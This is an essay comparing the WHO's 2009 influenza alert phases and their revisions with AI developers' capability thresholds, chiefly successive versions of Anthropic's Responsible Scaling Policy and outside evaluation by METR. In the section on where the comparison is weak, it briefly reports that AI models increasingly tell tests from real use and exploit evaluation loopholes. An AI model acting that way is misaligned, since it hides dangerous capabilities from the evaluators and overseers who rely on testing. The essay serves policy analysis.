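# Designing AI Capability Thresholds: Lessons from the WHO's Pandemic Alert Phases

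## What a threshold trigger is, in disease control and in AI

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that ties a stated condition to a stated action. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, wrote one for influenza in 1999. It was a scale of numbered alert phases, each with its own criterion, and governments could build their emergency plans around it. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also written triggers. They describe capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or government has said it will act, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one.

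In both disease control and AI, a threshold trigger ties costly action to a line drawn before anyone understood the danger. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) gives an unusually full record of how this went for influenza. It reports the findings of a Review Committee of outside experts, led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, which read the WHO's internal documents and took testimony from vaccine makers and critics of the organisation. The committee found that a decade of planning had centred on avian influenza A (H5N1), which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but seldom passed between people. The virus that set off the alert in 2009 was H1N1, which reached several countries within days and in the vast majority of cases did not put people in hospital.

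AI developers have much less history on which to base their thresholds than public health agencies do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

A threshold trigger has five parts. The indicator is what somebody measures, such as the number of countries with outbreaks. The cut-off is the value of the indicator at which the rule applies, and the decider is the person or body with the authority to declare that the value has been reached. The consequence is the action that follows. The exit is the condition under which the alert ends. The WHO and the AI companies have each defined some of these parts precisely and left others almost undefined, but they differ in which ones.

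### The six alert phases

The WHO's guidance document *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response* (2009), published in April of that year, set out the version of the phases in force during the 2009 pandemic. It replaced the 2005 criteria after a 17-month revision that drew more than 600 public comments. The WHO kept six phases because countries had already built plans around that number, but rewrote the criteria to rest on "observable phenomena".

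| Phase | Criterion (April 2009) | WHO's estimate of the probability of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reports that an influenza virus circulating in animals has infected people | Uncertain |
| 2 | An influenza virus circulating in domesticated or wild animals has infected people | Uncertain |
| 3 | An animal virus, or one that mixes genes from animal and human strains, has caused scattered cases or small clusters in people, but spreads between them too weakly to sustain outbreaks in a community | Uncertain |
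| 4 | Verified person-to-person spread of such a virus, strong enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Medium to high |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks of the same virus in at least two countries of one WHO region | High to certain |
| 6 | In addition to Phase 5, sustained community outbreaks in at least one country of another WHO region | Pandemic in progress |

The indicator in every phase is where the virus is and how it spreads. Up to Phase 4, the cut-offs are biological. From Phase 5, they are counts of countries and of the six WHO regions, so an outsider can check them fairly easily. Some judgment is still needed to decide when an outbreak is "sustained" and when it has reached the community level.

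The WHO's Director-General decided which phase to declare, and it was mostly governments that had to act on the decision. In Phases 1 to 3 they were to write and rehearse their plans. At Phase 4 the affected country and the WHO could attempt rapid containment, an operation to stop the first outbreak with antiviral drugs, isolation and quarantine. Modellers allowed three weeks at most for this. At Phases 5 and 6 each affected country was to carry out its national plan. The guidance also set out how the alert would end, with a post-peak period and then a post-pandemic period once influenza had returned to its usual seasonal level in most countries with adequate surveillance.

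The WHO stressed that it had not designed the phases in the table as a forecast, and that the risk in the first three was unknown. But it attached probabilities to the later phases and called Phase 5 "a strong signal that a pandemic is imminent", which a minister would reasonably have taken for a prediction. WHO guidance issued from 2013 separated the global phases from national actions, and the 2009 scale is no longer in force.

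### The International Health Regulations

The phases were guidance and applied only to influenza. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which came into force in their present form in 2007, are legally binding on 194 states and much broader, covering chemical and radiological hazards as well as infections. They oblige states to report serious disease threats and allow the Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

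The IHR define a PHEIC as "an extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, countries or deaths, but the IHR do specify a procedure. Only the Director-General can determine that an event is a PHEIC, and only after seeking the non-binding advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The Director-General must also consult the committee before issuing temporary recommendations, for instance on travel and trade, and before ending the emergency. States that impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends have to justify them, but there is no penalty for refusing. The WHO's Review Committee called this lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural shortcoming of the IHR.

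The phases had sharp cut-offs, while the PHEIC has a loose cut-off but a clear rule for who decides. A declaration under one did not require a declaration under the other, and in 2009 both were in force at once. IHR amendments in force since September 2025 have added an alert level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency.

### If-then commitments

The AI counterpart, the if-then commitment, took shape in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. In his example, the capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer could release such a model only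 in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. It could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights can undo its training to refuse. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

Part of the appeal is political. People who expect such a model soon and people who think it will never arrive can both accept the promise, since the sceptics give up little beyond the cost of running tests.

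Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder. The ideal experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, would ask novices to make and release a weapon with a model's help and compare them with a control group that had none. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions in biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model could. A commitment may therefore include a buffer and take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. In practice, a company can add safeguards because it has failed to show that its model is below the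 tripwire, without having to show that the model has reached it.

The best-documented framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the developer Anthropic first published in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers meaning stricter safeguards. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Biosafety levels prescribe how a laboratory must contain what it holds, whereas the WHO's alert phases inform the world about a pathogen that is already circulating. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had changed this commitment to allow the company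 to deploy or store a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

The version of February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), supplies a concrete threshold. It covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The indicator is the help a model gives to such people. The cut-off is the word "significantly", with no figure attached. Anthropic is the decider. The consequence is a set of ASL-3 protections, which include:

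- classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers
- access controls for trusted users whom the company exempts from that screening
- deliberate attacks by testers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and intelligence on new ways round the safeguards
- security controls against the theft of model weights

Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving these protections. The threshold has no condition for lifting them, and so no equivalent of the WHO's post-pandemic period.

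The same version loosened the promise as a whole. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also stopped organising its thresholds around ASLs, although the ASL-3 protections keep their name. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026, list of revisions). Eadicicco (2026) reports that by the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

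Frameworks of this kind are now common among the leading developers. In 2024, Karnofsky counted three relatively detailed ones, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 16 companies that had announced they intended to write one. The three differed in how tightly they tied capability levels to specific responses. OpenAI tied its "high" and "critical" ratings to limits on deployment and development, while Google DeepMind at that time left safeguards to be decided case by case. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most frameworks are still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on them.

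### Where the comparison is weak

Many parties can detect a circulating virus. The WHO's Review Committee described an influenza surveillance network of 136 national centres in 106 countries, which collected more than 175,000 patient samples a year and sent about 2,000 viruses to specialist laboratories. The network had gaps, especially in Africa, but no single government controlled the evidence. News also spreads outside official channels. Early in the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, unconfirmed reports of an unusual respiratory disease circulated in electronic forums well before the virus had a name.

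The developer of an unreleased AI model holds the model and runs most of the tests. Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale, but a threshold that governs release has to work before then. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies. They were writing about an exception, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 11 weeks with internal data that Anthropic supplied and also interviewed staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company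 has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and calls for legislation on testing and auditing. Without such a law, Anthropic decides whether to give outsiders this access.

Testing an AI model can also change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Influenza laboratories make mistakes too, but a virus does not behave more mildly because it is being tested.

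An AI developer is also in a different position from the WHO. The WHO did not make the influenza virus and could only warn governments, which then bore most of the burden of acting. A developer makes the model it is judging and can hold it back, but it also bears the losses from the delay. Lessons from influenza about how to word or announce a threshold therefore carry over to AI more easily than lessons about who should decide.

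The largest difference is timing. Phases 5 and 6 were defined by events that had already happened, first outbreaks in two countries and then in another region. A capability threshold is supposed to take effect before anyone is harmed, though rapid containment at Phase 4 was also an attempt to stop a pandemic from starting. With influenza, people could at least argue about a count of countries, whereas a capability threshold may rest on a forecast. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks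 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low, but had found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

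## The 2009 influenza alert, from first cases to Phase 6

The virus behind the 2009 pandemic had been spreading in Mexico for weeks before anyone recognized it as new. According to the WHO's Review Committee, Mexican health officials saw small outbreaks of influenza-like illness around the country in February and early March and attributed them to the end of a flu season that was busier than the previous year's. By 6 April, an outbreak in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people, had reached 444 cases. Local media speculated about pollution from the farms. Staff at the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's office for the Americas, picked up the reports and asked Mexico about them. On 12 April, Mexico confirmed the outbreak and reported that it might be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

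Two children in neighbouring counties of southern California fell ill with influenza at the end of March. Both recovered, but nobody could identify the subtype, so their samples went to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In mid-April its scientists found a virus, apparently from pigs, that nobody had seen before in people or animals. By then Mexico's influenza season seemed to be ending oddly, and doctors there were treating severe illness in young and previously healthy people, also from an influenza virus that matched no known subtype. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States established that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical.

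The next day Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, including 59 deaths. On 25 April the Emergency Committee met for the first time, by teleconference, and advised Margaret Chan, the WHO's Director-General, that a PHEIC was under way. She declared it the same day. The committee wanted to know more about how the virus spread and what illness it caused before advising anything further, so the pandemic alert stayed at Phase 3. The WHO had posted the new version of the phases on its website that day, and nobody had practice applying the criteria.

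Chan raised the alert to Phase 4 on 27 April. Drug Store News' *World Health Organization announces flu pandemic alert change* (2009) gives the WHO's confirmed count as 40 cases in the United States, 26 in Mexico with seven deaths, six in Canada and one in Spain. Two days later the count was 148 cases in nine countries, and an infant in Texas had become the first person to die outside Mexico. Chan consulted three officers of the Emergency Committee rather than the full committee. They agreed that the virus had technically already met the criterion for Phase 5, and she announced the move to Phase 5 that evening. ISHN's *WHO raises pandemic alert to Phase 5* quotes her as saying that all countries should "immediately activate their pandemic preparedness plans".

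The alert had risen two phases in two days. It then stayed at Phase 5 for six weeks.

### Why containment was already impossible

The action specific to Phase 4 was rapid containment at the source. Yet the World Health Organization's *Statement by WHO Director-General, Dr Margaret Chan* (2009), which announced Phase 4, also said that containment was "not feasible" and that countries should focus on mitigation, meaning limiting the harm caused by the virus.

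The plan dated from late 2005. The response to SARS had shown that a global operation could change the course of an epidemic, and two modelling studies published that year suggested that something similar might work against influenza. Health workers would have to find and report the first cases and have the drugs, quarantine and border controls in place within the modellers' three-week limit. The WHO's Review Committee notes that nobody was likely to attempt this if the virus had already spread widely when it was discovered.

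In 2009 at least six weeks passed between the early outbreaks in Mexico and the laboratory results of 23 April. The three weeks available for containment had run out before anyone knew there was a new virus, so a quicker decision in Geneva would have made no difference. The planners had also been thinking of H5N1, whose first clusters might well have stayed small and would probably have been deadly enough for doctors to notice early. H1N1 caused mostly mild illness, at a time of year when people expect influenza, and travellers carried it abroad within days. The committee judged that rapid containment "was never really feasible".

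Phase 4 therefore served a different purpose from the one in the guidance. Keiji Fukuda, who led the WHO's influenza work as acting assistant director-general, told reporters that the Emergency Committee had wanted to give countries "a strong signal" to strengthen their preparations, according to UN News' *UN cranks up global pandemic alert level to phase 4* (2009). The WHO had accepted a donation of three million courses of the antiviral oseltamivir to use in a containment operation. After moving to Phase 5, it began sending the same number of courses to Mexico and 71 low-income countries.

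AI commitments that call for safeguards before release have a similar weakness because they depend on a test finding the capability in time, so some include a buffer. Phase 4 had no such buffer, because the WHO could declare it only after verifying that the virus could sustain outbreaks in a community.

### The six weeks between Phase 5 and Phase 6

Phase 6 required sustained community outbreaks in a second WHO region. Medical Xpress' *No evidence to raise pandemic flu alert level to phase six* (2009) reported that Fukuda saw no evidence of this on 30 April. The first serious candidate was Japan, where confirmed cases jumped from 4 to 129 over a weekend in mid-May. Most of the new patients were high school students who had not been abroad. On 18 May, CIDRAP News' *WHO is urged to go slow on declaring pandemic* (2009) noted that community spread in a second region would mean moving to Phase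 6.

That Monday was also the opening day of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, and several governments used it to ask Chan not to declare a pandemic yet. Alan Johnson, the British health secretary, led them, with support from China, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland, among others. He wanted Chan to take severity into account and to have more flexibility "rather than follow a mechanistic process". His main worry was that a declaration could lead manufacturers to switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine. Seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and Johnson told the Associated Press, in a report carried in CBS News' *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response*, that stopping seasonal production could kill more people than the new virus would. The health minister of Mexico, which had virtually shut down its economy for several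 days, complained that people did not understand the numbers and thought a higher phase meant that things were worse.

Johnson's argument about vaccines was serious, but it was an objection to the design of the trigger, which the WHO had finished revising less than four weeks earlier after a 17-month public process. Chan told the assembly that she would follow its instructions "carefully, particularly concerning criteria for a move to phase 6". The alert level did not change. CBS News reported, "WHO bent to their wishes." Johnson denied interfering, saying the decision still belonged to the WHO and its experts.

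Over the following weeks officials gave several reasons for waiting. On 21 May, according to WVIA (2009), a US public broadcaster, Chan said that the WHO was not seeing the same spread in the Southern Hemisphere. The criterion for Phase 6 did not mention hemispheres. On 26 May, with the outbreak still under way, Fukuda announced that the WHO would ask outside experts whether to change the definitions of the phases. Southeast Asian governments had also asked for this. CIDRAP News' *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases* (2009) reports Fukuda's answer when reporters asked why the WHO was so reluctant. He argued that the earlier steps had brought "real gains" in attention and resources, but that many countries were now responding properly, so Phase 6 might mean extra work for little benefit, along with panic or cynicism.

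One reporter asked whether people would think that the WHO was bowing to political pressure. Fukuda replied by recalling 1976, when the US government launched a nationwide vaccination campaign against a swine influenza pandemic that never came. He concluded that officials should respond to what was actually happening and not get trapped by their own earlier decisions. An article in TIME that month took the opposite view, arguing that it was a mistake to wait to learn how virulent a new disease was before raising a global alarm, because finding out takes time and influenza viruses can change.

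The WHO ultimately kept its criteria and worked on a description of severity to publish with any declaration. On 3 June, Australian officials acknowledged sustained community transmission in the state of Victoria, which had 521 cases (CIDRAP News, 2009). Australia and Japan both belong to the WHO's Western Pacific region, so on a plain reading the virus now met the criterion. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Fukuda said that day that the WHO was "getting really very close" to declaring a pandemic but first wanted to reduce the risk of panic, trade embargoes, border closures and emergency departments full of worried but healthy people. *WHO 'very close' to declaring a pandemic* (CIDRAP News, 2009) also quotes Chan, who thought that a pandemic appeared to be under way "on the surface of it" but was waiting for "indisputable evidence".

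Chan spoke to a group of the affected countries on 10 June and convened the Emergency Committee the next day. The committee was unanimous, and she declared Phase 6 that evening. PBS News Hour's *WHO Declares Global Swine Flu Pandemic* (2009) put the count at 28,774 cases and 144 deaths in 74 countries. That was nearly 200 times as many confirmed cases as when Phase 5 was declared, although such figures depend heavily on how much each country tests.

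Critics later accused the WHO of rushing to Phase 6 to benefit vaccine manufacturers, some of whose contracts took effect with the declaration. The WHO's Review Committee found instead that the WHO had delayed until sustained community spread in several regions was "undeniably occurring". The news reports from May and June support the committee's account. The length of the delay depends on what "sustained" means. It was 24 days counting from the jump in Japan's cases, or eight if those cases were still only clusters in schools and the criterion was not met until Australia's acknowledgement.

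Fukuda said openly that the WHO was waiting until governments and the public were ready for the news, although the committee's wording suggests that it was waiting only for evidence. The effect of the ministers' pressure is harder to judge, because Chan and Fukuda shared many of the ministers' worries and might have waited anyway.

The delay was at least visible to outsiders. The criterion was based on countries and regions, so reporters with no access to the WHO's deliberations could compare it with the published case reports and ask why the WHO had not acted. If an AI developer hesitated for three weeks over whether a model could "significantly" help a novice make a weapon, probably nobody outside the company would know.

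### Explaining that Phase 6 meant spread

The WHO had to announce its highest level of alert while persuading people that the disease had not become more dangerous. Two days before the declaration, Fukuda told reporters that Phase 6 "does not mean that the severity of the situation has increased". He conceded that people would naturally expect a higher phase to call for more concern. On 11 June Chan described the pandemic as moderate, a term the WHO had not defined. She said that most patients recovered fully, often without treatment, and that she did not expect a sudden jump in deaths (World Health Organization, 2009, press conference transcript). She again advised against travel restrictions and border closures. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, explained that the higher level described how far the virus had spread and was not in itself a reason for alarm (UN News, *Ban stresses preparedness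 as UN declares global flu pandemic*, 2009).

This was accurate, but it went against what the public had learned to expect. After years of planning for H5N1, many people thought of a pandemic as a deadly worldwide plague, and until early May a page on the WHO's website had described pandemics in those terms. When Chan announced Phase 5, she had said that it was "all of humanity that is under threat during a pandemic", and at the World Health Assembly she wondered whether this was the calm before the storm. Both remarks were defensible given how little anyone knew about the virus, but they were hard to reconcile with the message that the phases measured only geography.

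Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, thought the delay itself was "pretty sensible". In *Reactions to the WHO's Phase 6 Declaration* (2009), he identifies two worries behind it: that the word "pandemic" would frighten people unduly, and that a mild pandemic would make them complacent. He thought the announcement did relatively little to address either.

The WHO was also less prepared for the declaration than the long wait would suggest. It sent its country offices guidance packs on severity, public health measures and risk communication only the day before, and its Review Committee thought they would have been more useful earlier. On the day, WHO staff briefed some journalists ahead of others. The president of the UN correspondents' association complained at the press conference that this had caused chaos in newsrooms, and Chan apologised.

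The WHO cut back its communications just as it moved to its highest alert level. At the peak in May, more than 45 communications officers had answered enquiries around the clock, and the website at one point had almost two million visits in three hours. In mid-June the WHO disbanded this team and left three people, later six, to do the work. It also ended its routine press conferences on the pandemic, so journalists no longer had a regular opportunity to ask questions. Fukuda still briefed reporters in July, as the World Health Organization's *Transcript of virtual press conference with Dr Keiji Fukuda* (2009) shows, and again the following January.

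The WHO's Review Committee called the decision "ill-advised". Chan and her staff testified that they could not have kept up the earlier effort because the WHO had too little money, too few people and other work to do. The timing was still unfortunate, because criticism of the WHO's response began to appear in the media in July, including the charge that it had hurried for the sake of the drug industry. The WHO first answered that charge publicly almost five months later, in a briefing note posted on its website on 3 December. It had spent weeks worrying about how people would take the announcement but had made little provision for explaining it afterwards.

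### The death toll and the charge of overreaction

By August 2010, when Chan declared the pandemic over, countries had recorded about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. This is a minimum, since many people died without being tested. Fineberg (2014), in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, cites two later estimates based on models. In 2012, Dawood and colleagues estimated 105,700 to 395,600 deaths worldwide, and in 2013, Simonsen and colleagues estimated 123,000 to 203,000. The lowest of these figures is more than five times the confirmed count, and the highest is about 21 times.

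Fineberg compares these totals with a relatively mild year of seasonal influenza. Seasonal influenza kills as many as 500,000 people in a typical year, and the pandemic of 1918–19 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. Seasonal influenza mostly kills the frail and elderly, but 87% of those who died in the 2009 pandemic in the United States were under 65. The WHO's Review Committee cites estimates that the risk of death there was seven times as high as in a typical season for children and 12 times as high for working adults. The pandemic therefore took more years of life than an ordinary season, even though it did not kill more people.

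The 2009 outbreak was a pandemic by the WHO's own criterion, which concerned only spread, although some critics called it "fake". By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed the virus in more than 214 countries and territories.

A better-founded complaint is that the alert led people to expect far more deaths than there were. Governments had planned for something like H5N1, and experts still expected many deaths well after Phase 6 was declared. In August 2009 a council of scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The midpoint was five times the later estimates of actual deaths. In this sense 2009 was a false alarm, though the virus may have killed several hundred thousand people worldwide.

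The death toll cannot show whether the WHO was wrong to raise the alert. The committee held that reasonable criticism must rest on what people knew at the time, and nobody had these estimates in June 2009. The low toll also does not prove that the precautions worked. Vaccine arrived only in the autumn, after months of spread, and Chan partly credited "pure good luck", because the virus had not mutated into a more lethal form.

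The word "overreaction" is most useful for specific measures that had no support in the evidence at the time. Egypt's slaughter of its pigs in the spring of 2009 is a clear example. The virus was spreading from person to person, there was no sign that pigs or pork were infecting anyone, and the WHO's alert had not called for a cull.

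## How the threshold is worded, and what happens when the wording changes

The H1N1 outbreak of 2009 counts as a pandemic under some editions of the WHO's guidance but not others. The WHO published criteria for declaring a pandemic in 1999 and rewrote them in 2005 and 2009. All three editions concern a new influenza virus that spreads between people, but they differ on how new the virus has to be, how far it must have spread and whether it must be dangerous.

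### One virus under three sets of criteria

Under the 1999 guidance, the WHO would declare a pandemic once a new subtype of influenza A had caused several outbreaks in at least one country and had spread to others. The pattern of disease also had to suggest that at least one group of people was likely to suffer "serious morbidity and mortality". Subtypes are the broad families of influenza A, named after two of the virus's surface proteins, as in H1N1 or H5N1.

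The 2009 virus met the geographical condition almost at once. By 27 April it had caused several outbreaks in Mexico, and laboratories had confirmed cases in three other countries. The condition about illness and death is harder to apply. Young and previously healthy people were dying in Mexico, and they would count as such a group. But most patients elsewhere had a mild illness, and the guidance asked for a consistent pattern, so a committee could have argued either way that spring. It would also have had to decide how to apply the word "subtype", because an earlier H1N1 virus had returned in 1977 and its descendants were still causing seasonal influenza in 2009.

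The 2005 guidance dropped the condition about severity and spelled out the one about novelty, defining a new subtype as one that had not circulated in people for at least several decades, so that the great majority had no immunity to it. Phase 6 now required only "increased and sustained transmission in the general population". The 2009 virus was spreading this way by June, but it belonged to a subtype that people had caught the winter before.

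In April 2009 the WHO stopped requiring a new subtype. Its new criteria covered any animal influenza virus, or any mixture of animal and human strains, that could sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 6 depended on where those outbreaks occurred.

| Guidance | How new the virus must be | How far it must have spread | Severity | The 2009 virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | New subtype | Several outbreaks in one country, and spread to others | Serious illness and death likely in at least one group | Not a pandemic: old subtype, severity arguable |
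| 2005 | Subtype absent from people for decades | Increased and sustained spread in the general population | No condition | Not a pandemic: old subtype |
| 2009 | Animal virus or animal–human mixture | Community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region and one country of another | No condition | A pandemic, by 11 June at the latest |

The 2009 text probably described the biology best of the three. A virus can belong to a familiar subtype and still differ enough from its relatives to cause epidemics in both hemispheres within months, as the 2009 virus did. Under a literal reading of the 2005 text, this was not a pandemic, even though 74 countries had reported cases. But the 2009 text also allowed the WHO to declare a pandemic for a mostly mild disease, and the plans governments had tied to such a declaration assumed a much more severe one.

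The dates count against the idea that the WHO wrote the new criteria to fit H1N1. The revision took 17 months, so it began in late 2007, well over a year before the first known outbreaks in Mexico. But the WHO was unlucky, or careless, to publish it on the day it declared an international emergency, because anyone who later compared the two editions could think the wording had been changed for H1N1.

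### The web page altered on 4 May 2009

The accusation that the WHO changed its definition mostly concerned a sentence on its website. Since at least early 2003, its page on pandemic preparedness had opened with the statement that a new influenza virus to which people have no immunity results in several simultaneous epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a CNN reporter asked about it, the WHO deleted that phrase, leaving only the statement that a pandemic "may occur" when such a virus appears. The alert had been at Phase 5 for five days and would not reach Phase 6 for more than five weeks.

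Months later the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned mainly with human rights, cited the edit to argue that the WHO had changed the definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe. Others added that the WHO had done this under commercial pressure.

The WHO denied having changed any definition. It said the sentence had never been part of the formal definition, that it had never sent the sentence to member states, and that the document had been on its website for "some months". The last claim was wrong, since the sentence had been at the top of the page for more than six years. A WHO communications officer eventually conceded that people could have taken the sentence for a definition and that the organisation had confused the two.

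Removing the phrase from a web page could not have made it easier for the WHO to declare Phase 6, because the criterion for that phase was in the guidance, which had never included the phrase. Nick Phin of Britain's Health Protection Agency also pointed out that the guidance counted Phases 5 and 6 together as the pandemic period, so one could argue that the WHO had in effect declared the pandemic on 29 April, before anyone changed the page.

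But the critics had found a real inconsistency. For six years the WHO had told the public that pandemics kill enormous numbers of people, and it withdrew the statement only when a reporter pointed out that the new disease did not fit it. ECDC's *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, a commentary from the European Union's disease agency, blames "less informed readers" for assuming that every pandemic would be so deadly. This is unfair to those readers, because the WHO itself had told them so. The commentary also mentions a better explanation, Thomas Abraham's idea of "risk advocacy", in which officials perhaps overstate a danger to get people to prepare for it.

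### Whether the WHO ever had a definition

Peter Doshi, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the WHO and its critics were both partly right. In his account, the WHO had not changed its definition of pandemic influenza, because it had never had one. When journalists asked for the definition, the WHO referred them to its guidelines. According to ECDC, Doshi found that none of the three editions contained anything that could pass for a formal definition, although they did define phases. The criteria for those phases changed, which in his view undermined the WHO's claim to have applied fixed scientific rules.

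Doshi also thought the word "pandemic" had to imply severity. Countries had written pandemic plans, separate from their ordinary influenza programmes, on the assumption that a pandemic would need a different response. He saw little reason for separate plans if a pandemic could be no worse than a normal influenza season.

Heath Kelly, an epidemiologist in Melbourne, replied that a good definition already existed. Epidemiologists had long defined a pandemic as an epidemic that occurs worldwide or over a very wide area, crosses international boundaries and usually affects many people. This definition does not mention immunity, subtypes or severity, and the 2009 outbreak clearly fits it. Kelly thought the outbreak had fitted it several weeks before the WHO declared a pandemic, and that the WHO should have called it a pandemic and described its severity separately.

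Kelly's definition settles whether 2009 was a pandemic, but it would make a poor trigger. He acknowledged that seasonal influenza also crosses borders and infects many people every year, so he added that a true influenza pandemic spreads almost simultaneously around the world, including out of season. Someone would then have to decide how close to simultaneous the spread must be. The phases, despite their faults, specified which outbreaks to count. Doshi is more persuasive about the consequences, because governments had tied expensive plans to the word "pandemic" without agreeing on what it meant.

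The WHO's Review Committee took a position between the two. It kept spread as the only test of a pandemic but also wanted the WHO to measure the severity of every influenza epidemic. According to ECDC, the committee faulted the WHO for "inadequately dispelling confusion about the definition of a pandemic" and for being reluctant to admit its own part in the misunderstanding. The committee found the old description understandable given what people expected of H5N1. But Doshi pointed out that the description was already online in early 2003, when doctors knew of only 18 human cases of H5N1.

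### Anthropic's threshold for AI research, version by version

The WHO revised its pandemic criteria twice in ten years. Anthropic issued nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. The RSP's threshold for AI research and development is the most useful one to follow, because the company has repeatedly reworded it and has now declared it met.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense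 of potential threats", but had since concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

| RSP version | Wording of the threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | None |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Lower level: a model that could "fully automate the work" of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Upper level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
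| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same idea, clarified to mean double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect", plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

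Version 2.2 put a number on the upper level. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training a factor of 3, for a total of about 35 a year when multiplied together. Two years of progress at that rate is 35 times 35, which the company rounded to 1,000, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase within one year. One of the three inputs was an informal guess, but outsiders could redo the calculation with their own estimates.

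The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is harder to apply than the earlier wording, which used the average for a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. The company now compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic therefore has to decide when the help became significant and estimate how fast it would have moved without it.

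### How much a clarification can change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took it to mean doubling the rate at which capabilities improve, and others thought it could mean doubling what researchers get done. Five weeks later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate of capability improvement. Anthropic described this on its website as a minor update that did not significantly change the substance, but the changelog inside the policy mentions "some substantive changes" to match what the company had intended.

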